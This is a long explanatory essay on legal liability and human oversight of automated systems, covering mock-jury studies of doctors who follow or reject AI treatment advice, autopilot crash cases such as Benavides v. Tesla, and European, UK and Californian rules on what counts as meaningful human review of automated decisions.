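Doctors can disagree with software about how to treat a patient as well as about what an image shows. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied disagreements over treatment with a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 milligrams, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version.

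Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame. After removing people who had misunderstood the case, the researchers had 1,356 answers. Their four averages are easiest to compare by the dose the patient received:

| Dose the patient received | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
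| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice therefore scored slightly better than one who ignored the AI and gave the standard dose. This is surprising because courts have traditionally protected doctors who follow customary practice. In a real lawsuit, a judge might dismiss the claim against the doctor who gave the standard dose before it reached a jury.

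The preference for following AI seems to have weakened since then. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023 and 2024 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Following the AI raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants still rated a doctor who accepted the advice clearly higher than one who rejected it. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, they rated the two about equally.

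The team also tested 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice from the software than to accept it.

Tobia and colleagues described accepting standard advice as a way to reduce liability. But their study had no group in which the doctor worked without AI, so they could not tell whether agreeing with the AI lowers a doctor's liability or disagreeing raises it. Bernstein's first experiment did have such a group, and its results suggest that the main effect is a penalty for disagreement. The two kinds of case may differ, however, because a doctor who follows bad treatment advice can say the advice led to the decision, while a radiologist who misses a bleed has personally failed to see it.

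### What online vignettes leave out

Participants in these experiments read a short account alone and answered on a screen. A real jury hears expert witnesses for both sides, who might disagree about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The scan remains on file, as AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* points out, so the patient's expert can show jurors where the bleed was. A defense expert could show them normal scans that the same software had flagged. Either kind of testimony could matter more to jurors than the fact that the radiologist disagreed with the software.

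A single instruction from the judge can also change how much blame a doctor receives. Participants in the *Nature Health* experiment received a brief definition of the duty of care, but they judged only the radiologist. In an actual case, jurors might also be able to blame the hospital or the software's maker. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About a third blamed the AI to some degree. When told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, they often moved that blame to the user or the victim.

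Participants did not deliberate, so their answers could understate the effect on verdicts. If 75 percent of the public would side with the patient, a randomly chosen jury of 12 has about a 95 percent chance of starting with a majority for the patient. If only 53 percent would, the chance falls to about 47 percent. If juries usually reach the verdict most jurors favored at the start, a second reading would change more verdicts than the individual answers suggest. But discussion could also shrink the effect, for example if one juror persuades the others that two failed readings are no better than one.

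More than half of Bernstein's participants blamed the radiologist even when no AI was involved, so the percentages are more useful for comparing versions of a case than for predicting how often patients would win.

### What the results encourage doctors to do

The results give radiologists a reason to go along with a positive flag. In the example of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who dismissed all 100 flags would be right 50 times, but jurors would see only cases in which the AI was right, because nobody sues over a correctly dismissed flag. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's experiments, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". When radiologists go along with flags for this reason, patients pay for extra scans and worry about the results. But a stroke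 patient may also have a claim if a doctor withholds t-PA because of a false flag and the patient loses the benefit of the drug.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to detect brain bleeds. Twenty-one were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the software, and 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. These answers don't show that the radiologists ordered more tests.

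Doctors also have a reason to document their review, since jurors can give credit for a first reading only if they know about it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected AI output. But such a record, like an archived mammography mark, can count against the doctor. One of the ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how documenting that decision would affect liability.

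An extra reading can protect patients as well as provide a legal defense. Bernstein's team expects a reading without AI to take more time but reduce automation bias and make diagnoses more accurate, though the mock-jury experiment did not measure accuracy. The benefit depends on how carefully the radiologist reads. A radiologist who only glanced at the scan before opening the AI result could truthfully report two readings but would be little more likely to find a bleed.

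Carey describes a stronger check at vRad, which runs AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the two disagree, a second radiologist reviews the scan and can send the case back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. This gives the company a chance to correct a missed bleed. But a radiologist who refuses to change a wrong report has dismissed a colleague's concern as well as the AI's finding, and none of these experiments tested how jurors would judge that.

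## How closely must a person watch an autopilot?

A person supervising an autopilot has less time to review than a radiologist, who can look at a scan twice before signing the report. The supervisor has to catch a steering or braking error while the vehicle is moving, often within seconds, and may have had nothing to correct for the past hour. Courts began ruling on the supervisor's legal duties long before cars could steer themselves.

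### Switching on a device does not transfer the duty

In the 1960s, New Jersey police clocked Milton Packin at 69 mph in a 50 mph zone. He had set his cruise control to 50 and stopped looking at the speedometer. He testified that the car "took off", and argued that he had not been driving because the device was controlling the speed. In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld his conviction. The judges held that a motorist who relies on an automatic device is still driving, and is "no less responsible for its operation" if the device fails. Packin could have switched off the cruise control by touching the brake.

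In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas upheld a $10 fine against Keith Baker for driving 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. Baker offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating, and that the car did not slow down at once when he hit the off button, hit the coast button and tapped the brakes. The court held that this was not a defense. It thought that a sudden brake or throttle failure would be different, because a car cannot run without those parts, whereas Baker had "voluntarily delegated partial control" to the cruise control.

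Both men had broken speed limits, and a driver can be guilty of speeding without being careless. Baker, for example, seems to have reacted much as a careful driver would. The rulings therefore establish that the driver keeps the duty, but not how closely the driver must watch.

In July 1947 an army fighter on automatic control, flying at 220 mph over Ohio, struck a small plane and killed its pilot, Walter Hyde, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds, during which he would have covered nine tenths of a mile. He did not know that he had hit another plane until he returned to base. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed of the federal court in northern Ohio found the government liable for negligence. He called the duty to keep "a proper and constant lookout" in a plane under robot control "unavoidable", especially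 on an established airway.

Federal aviation rules now make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the "final authority" over how it operates. They also require pilots to watch for other aircraft whenever the weather allows. Neither rule specifies how often a pilot must look, so a court still has to decide whether a particular lookout was good enough.

### Cars that assist and cars that drive

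The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), whose standards the car industry uses, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed together, but the driver must watch the road and correct the car when needed. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, and the person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system can also bring the car to a safe stop without help, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. The important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, because a person is still the driver below Level 3. A test car designed for a higher level also needs a driver as long as its developer relies on a person to catch its mistakes.

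Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, alone in an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to turn off whenever its own system was driving. Vasquez was looking down for much of the trip. Police said she was streaming a television show on her phone, but she said she was only listening to it.

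The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not decide liability, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires a gross departure from reasonable care. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

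In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, an ordinary owner, was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, when his Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received two years of probation in 2023.

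Neither case went to trial, so no jury or appeals court decided how much watching the law required. The cases do show that prosecutors will charge the person behind the wheel even when the machine made the first mistake.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles from his office to his home in Key Largo, Florida. He was on the phone trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. On Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road, Autopilot was steering the car and limiting it to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Autopilot kept steering, and the dashboard displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake.

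About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

McGee blamed himself, telling the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) cites Tesla records showing that he had collected 23 "strikeouts", which shut off Autopilot after a driver ignores repeated warnings, in three months of ownership. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into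 drive, and switched Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash.

McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family for an undisclosed sum, and they went to trial against Tesla. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reports, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed only its own share of these compensatory damages:

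| | Total loss | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Together | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. These punish a defendant for its own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. The total was about $243 million, four times the $60 million the plaintiffs had offered to settle for, according to Fortune (2025).

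In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. That month, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

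Florida law generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the court applies the cap to Tesla's $42.6 million share, punitive damages fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it uses the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the jury's punitive award is well under the cap. Tesla wants the punitive damages removed. It cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another fatal Autopilot case. Tesla considers the evidence in the two cases nearly identical.

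### From the driver's eyes to the maker's design

Under the reasoning in *Packin*, McGee's admission would have established his own responsibility. Tesla argued that it also cleared the company, because a driver who knew his duty and ignored it was the only cause of the crash. Bloom rejected that argument before trial. As in the dispute over Dr. Booth's signature and Cerner's order screen, the injury could have more than one legal cause, and there was evidence that Autopilot's design had led McGee "to become complacent and over rely" on it. Jurors therefore had to consider both whether McGee had kept watch and whether Tesla had made it likely that a driver would.

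Florida has two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs proposed three changes:

- Tesla could have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for. The manual told drivers to use its steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch it on anyway.
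- It could have monitored drivers with a camera and made strikeouts harder to reset.
- It could have made the car brake or sound an alarm for the obstacles its cameras had detected, which included the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian.

Tesla (2025) answered each point in its motion after the verdict. It said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT-6 restricted it to particular roads. Tesla argued that the CT-6 was different because Cadillac let drivers take their hands off the wheel. According to the motion, only four models used a camera to monitor the driver. No car on sale would have stopped for a vehicle parked outside its lane while the driver was pressing the accelerator, and a car designed to do so might brake for things that were not there. Tesla also said that the software that recognized the Tahoe was only collecting data for future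 features and could not operate the brakes.

The last answer is strong. The others depend mostly on custom, which Judge Hand refused to treat as conclusive in a case about tug owners who had not fitted radios. Under Florida law, jurors must consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, but that included a camera already on sale in four models. Tesla has a better argument against keeping Autopilot off ordinary roads, since this would also withhold it from attentive drivers whom it might protect.

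Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Drivers drop phones in cars without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that she could only speculate about whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. She had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. But McGee testified that he relied on the system, and jurors were entitled to believe him.

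The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns the appeals court that verdicts like this will make companies abandon safety features for fear of how reckless users might misuse them. That could happen if juries held makers liable for every misuse. But the plaintiffs in this case had evidence that Tesla had recorded this driver's misuse 23 times and kept letting him reset the system.

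Who was hurt also mattered. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides was a bystander who had done nothing wrong. A driver who was 67 percent at fault for his own injuries would collect nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Carmakers may therefore pay for poor monitoring mainly when it harms somebody outside the car.

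### Turning attention into a measurement

No sensor can measure attention directly, so regulators have carmakers measure something that usually accompanies it, which for years was a hand on the wheel. A sensor in the steering column measures torque, the slight twisting force of a hand, and the car issues warnings when it detects none. United Nations Regulation 79 applies in the EU, the UK and Japan but not in the United States. It requires a car that keeps itself in lane to show a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and sound an alarm by 30 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must switch off the steering assistance within another 30 seconds.

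Drivers can easily fake torque. Tesla owners did it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the steering wheel, which the sensor registered as a hand. Even a real hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is paying attention. At a hearing in Riad's case, a Tesla engineer testified that the car had detected a hand on the wheel, although the data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash.

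McGee also passed the sensor check, which was meant to keep drivers attentive. Tesla says it detected his hands continuously for the last 20 seconds, while he steered with one hand and felt around for his phone with the other. He covered more than a third of a mile in those 20 seconds, at 62 mph. Although he was looking at the floor, Tesla used the reading in its defense, arguing that by holding the wheel he had "told Tesla's system that he was in control".

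The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that Autopilot's controls were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. It examined 956 Tesla crashes and linked at least 13 fatal ones to misuse of the system, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

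A driver can learn to silence a single warning chime, but suspension still takes the feature away. Cummings thought suspension would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot on the day of the crash. But Tesla still did not limit the system to suitable roads, and NHTSA, which had counted 20 crashes in updated cars, soon opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked.

The newer UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers more capable driver assistance and requires cars to monitor the driver's eyes, or the position of the head if the camera cannot see the eyes. The car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for about five seconds, and the warning grows more urgent if the driver does not look back.

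McGee's crash shows how much the choice of measurement matters. Suppose he looked down when he was 1,000 feet from the intersection, or 11 seconds away at his speed. A torque sensor would not have warned him, because he was holding the wheel. Even if he had let go at that moment, a 15-second limit would have run out after the crash. An eye tracker with a five-second limit would have warned him with about 545 feet left. Britain's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 240 feet at 60 mph, so he could probably have stopped in time.

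Eye tracking therefore comes much closer to measuring whether a driver is really checking, though a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else. It also creates a record, which the maker usually controls. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it, and the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025, according to Electrek. Tesla had argued in August that the dispute over the data was irrelevant to the crash and had prejudiced the jury.

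### Does the law blame the nearest human?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named the worry behind these cases in *Moral Crumple Zones*. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over a system takes the blame for what it did, which protects the technology and the company that built it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

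One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew put the plane into a stall. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. She argues that automation helped cause those errors, because it left the crew with little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them at the hardest moment.

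The Vasquez case fits the argument fairly well. Uber chose the software, disabled the emergency braking and had Vasquez watch alone for hours, but prosecutors charged only her. People are bad at monitoring for long periods. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

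One argument against excusing complacent drivers is that they keep real control of the car. Packin could have touched the brake, and McGee agreed that nothing had prevented him from stopping. The Air France crew faced a sudden emergency with misleading instruments, whereas McGee had a clear road, a working brake pedal and a stop sign he passed regularly. He also chose to speed and to reach for the phone. Vasquez was paid to watch. If the law excused drivers whenever automation made them complacent, pedestrians would lose a protection that often works.

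This reply justifies holding the driver responsible, but not the driver alone. Being able to brake at any moment is different from being able to stay alert for an hour with nothing to do, and the designer has more influence over alertness. A civil jury can divide the fault between driver and designer, as the jury in *Benavides* did. A criminal court can only convict or acquit the people and companies that prosecutors charge. Elish's criticism therefore applies more to the Uber prosecution than to the *Benavides* verdict.

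### Removing the duty to watch

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued two days before McGee's crash that monitoring "does not help much" once a system is dramatically more reliable than a person. Hand's formula supports his argument, but Autopilot was not yet that reliable, and Tesla itself decided how to describe it.

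The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government decide whether a car qualifies as self-driving. A car can qualify only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring the road to intervene. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act applies in England, Wales and Scotland, and ministers plan to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

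When an authorized system is driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. A company approved by the regulator, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for the driving and can face fines or lose its authorization. Under a separate 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates injured people first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also makes it an offense to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself unmonitored.

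The immunity would not have helped McGee, because his car needed a driver. Even in an authorized car, the user-in-charge may have to respond to a "transition demand", a signal to take over within a set time. Someone who is asleep or drunk cannot do that. When the time runs out, the immunity ends and the user-in-charge has a driver's responsibilities again, possibly after an hour of not watching the road. The regulator therefore has to decide how many seconds a person needs to put down a book and understand the traffic ahead.

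## When does a regulator accept that a human took the decision?

Someone refused a loan, a job or a benefit may struggle to learn whether a human or a machine made the decision, even though some of their rights in Europe depend on which it was. By contrast, the owner of a self-driving car can find out in advance whether the law treats a person or a company as responsible for the driving.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented, as Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* sets out. Even then, the organization must explain the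 decision and let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirms in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that the article does not apply if a person plays a significant part in the process. A bank with a real reviewer therefore does not have to qualify for one of the three exceptions or provide Article 22's safeguards, although it must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. This gives organizations a strong reason to put a person at the end of the process, regardless of what that person does.

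European regulators' joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018, require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision and rule out symbolic involvement, according to the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). An employee who routinely applies a computer's profiles to people, with no actual influence on the result, doesn't count as a human reviewer.

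### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it supplied the score and the lender chose how to use it.

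In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to a Dutch government summary published by the Dutch parliament, this applies even if a human takes the final decision.

The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had recommended this result in March. As Biber (2024) explains in *Between Humans and Machines*, Pikamäe reasoned that if lenders give the score more weight than anything else, it largely determines the outcome and the lender's own step is a formality. Pikamäe also thought a narrower reading would leave borrowers unable to use their rights to obtain information about the score or have it corrected.

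Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. A lender whose staff often lent to people with poor scores, after studying their payslips and rent payments, could argue that it did not draw strongly on the score, even though the same SCHUFA software produced it. The Court of Justice did not say how often a lender must depart from a score to make that argument.

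### What Uber could not show

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human reviewers in a case about four drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber told each driver that the decision was final. Three of the four messages did not say what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found meaningful human intervention in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports. The court accepted Uber's description of its process. The software applied dozens of rules, but only to flag possible fraud, such as a driver cancelling many rides in a short time. Employees on a specialist team in Kraków, Poland, then investigated. Internal protocols required them to consider facts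 beyond the software's report, and Uber deactivated an account only if two of them agreed.

The Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the drivers on April 4, 2023. It held that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the result, and several facts counted against the company:

- Uber's own privacy statement described deactivation for fraud as an automated decision.
- The messages to the drivers were general and mentioned no specific conduct.
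- Nothing showed that Uber had contacted the three drivers or heard their side.
- The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of a conversation, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side, describes this as a rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop".

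Uber described much the same procedure to both courts. The first accepted the description, while the second wanted evidence of what the employees had done in these drivers' cases. An organization that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that the review happened. A rule that two people must agree is not proof, because both can approve an alert without investigating it.

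The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible. An interview is better evidence than an internal protocol because the driver can confirm that it took place, and because it can give the reviewer information the software lacked. An interview does not prove that the interviewer was willing to change the result.

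The fourth driver also had no right to an explanation of how the software worked, because the court limited that right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that a person has the same interest in an explanation when an algorithm was crucial to the decision but a human took the final step, and prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which granted such a request in 2020. The objection is strong, because a brief but real review may leave someone with fewer rights than no review, even if it fails to correct the software's error.

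### The fine of 2026

In a separate Dutch case, the regulator announced a much larger penalty on August 21, 2026. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection regulators.

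In the 2023 case, the court had to judge a review that Uber said had taken place, whereas in 2026 the regulator found no review. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the investigation, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, and blocked drivers with low customer ratings temporarily or permanently.

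Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 percent. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine.

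The regulator found no reviewer, so the case gives little guidance on how carefully a reviewer must look, but it gives more on when the review must happen. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions "first". If software blocks a driver at eight in the morning and an employee lifts the block at six in the evening, the driver has still lost a day's income. Uber could reply that it cannot stop fraud in progress if an employee has to study every alert beforehand. That is a reasonable argument for allowing some automatic suspensions, but Article 22 deals with it through exceptions and safeguards, not by treating a later review as if it came before the decision.

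In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would make clear that a company may automate decisions about contracts even if a human could have taken them.

### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under Article 22A, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organizations may now take most such decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

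The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new test on March 31, 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for the reviewer, who should:

- assess the decision at a point when the assessment can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
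- have enough training and expertise to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. American courts accept samples in document review, but ad hoc spot checks are not enough for decisions about people, because nobody has looked at the unchecked decisions.

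The review must also come before the organization applies the decision. The people who built the system don't count as reviewers, and neither does someone who only types in the data. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's decision is solely automated because software sets the credit limit and an employee looks at the case only if the customer objects.

In another example, an employer's clocking-in system shows that a worker has often been late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. This is an easy case because the manager can understand lateness and ask the worker about it. A score built from hundreds of details about a person is much harder to question, and the ICO warns that reviewers may find profiling difficult to explain or challenge.

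The guidance does not appear to be final. On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still called the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice on the subject. It asked companies for evidence about AI agents by November 20 (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Article 22A already binds organizations, but the five criteria could still change.

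### The manager who glances at "red" candidates

The ICO has also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. These tools typically analyze candidates' answers and score how well each person fits the job. Most employers told the ICO that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose candidates themselves. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence often suggested otherwise, as managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

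The ICO's case study describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated.

This manager had the training and the information, and presumably the power to save a red candidate, but gave the red candidates no real consideration. Because the law applies to each decision separately, the same manager can take a human decision about one candidate and approve an automated one about the next.

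The red candidates got the least attention, and the employer was also least likely to question their treatment later. An employer eventually notices if a green candidate is a poor hire, but seldom learns that a red candidate would have been a good one.

The findings also make surveys of human oversight less reassuring. In government research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 percent of organizations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 2 percent reported no oversight. In 2024, 1 percent of UK businesses reported using automated decision-making, a figure the ICO suggests is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But most of the employers in its recruitment work believed that their own systems kept some human involvement, and the evidence suggested that they were wrong. In another survey, of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel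 staff, 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely.

An employer in this position has two lawful choices. It can have someone properly consider every candidate, or it can accept that the software decides and provide the safeguards. With 1,000 applicants and five minutes for each, the first choice takes about 83 hours. If the employer automates the rejections and 50 people ask for human intervention, reviewing those 50 takes about four hours, plus the time needed to inform everyone.

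The UK's approach gives organizations less reason than the EU's to pretend that a human reviewed a decision, because automation is usually lawful anyway. They still have some reason to do so, because an employer that calls its tool "decision support" avoids the safeguards on automated decisions. The safeguards also rely on rejected candidates to object, which is a weakness because many will not bother or won't know what the tool got wrong.

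### California and the EU AI Act

California's privacy regulator has adopted a test similar to the UK's. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by January 1, 2027. They will have to notify people in advance, explain on request how they used the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

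A business falls outside these rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide. The regulator dropped that wording, so a business now has more to gain from showing that it has a reviewer. California's separate rules on employment discrimination cover even software that only helps a person decide, so an employer cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer.

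Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

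These duties were supposed to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

| Rule | What it expects of the reviewer | Effect of adequate review |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence, with the authority and competence to change the decision | The restriction does not apply |
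| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Meaningful involvement in each decision | The safeguards for automated decisions do not apply |
| California privacy rules | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of relevant information, authority to change the decision | The rules on notice, explanation and opting out do not apply |
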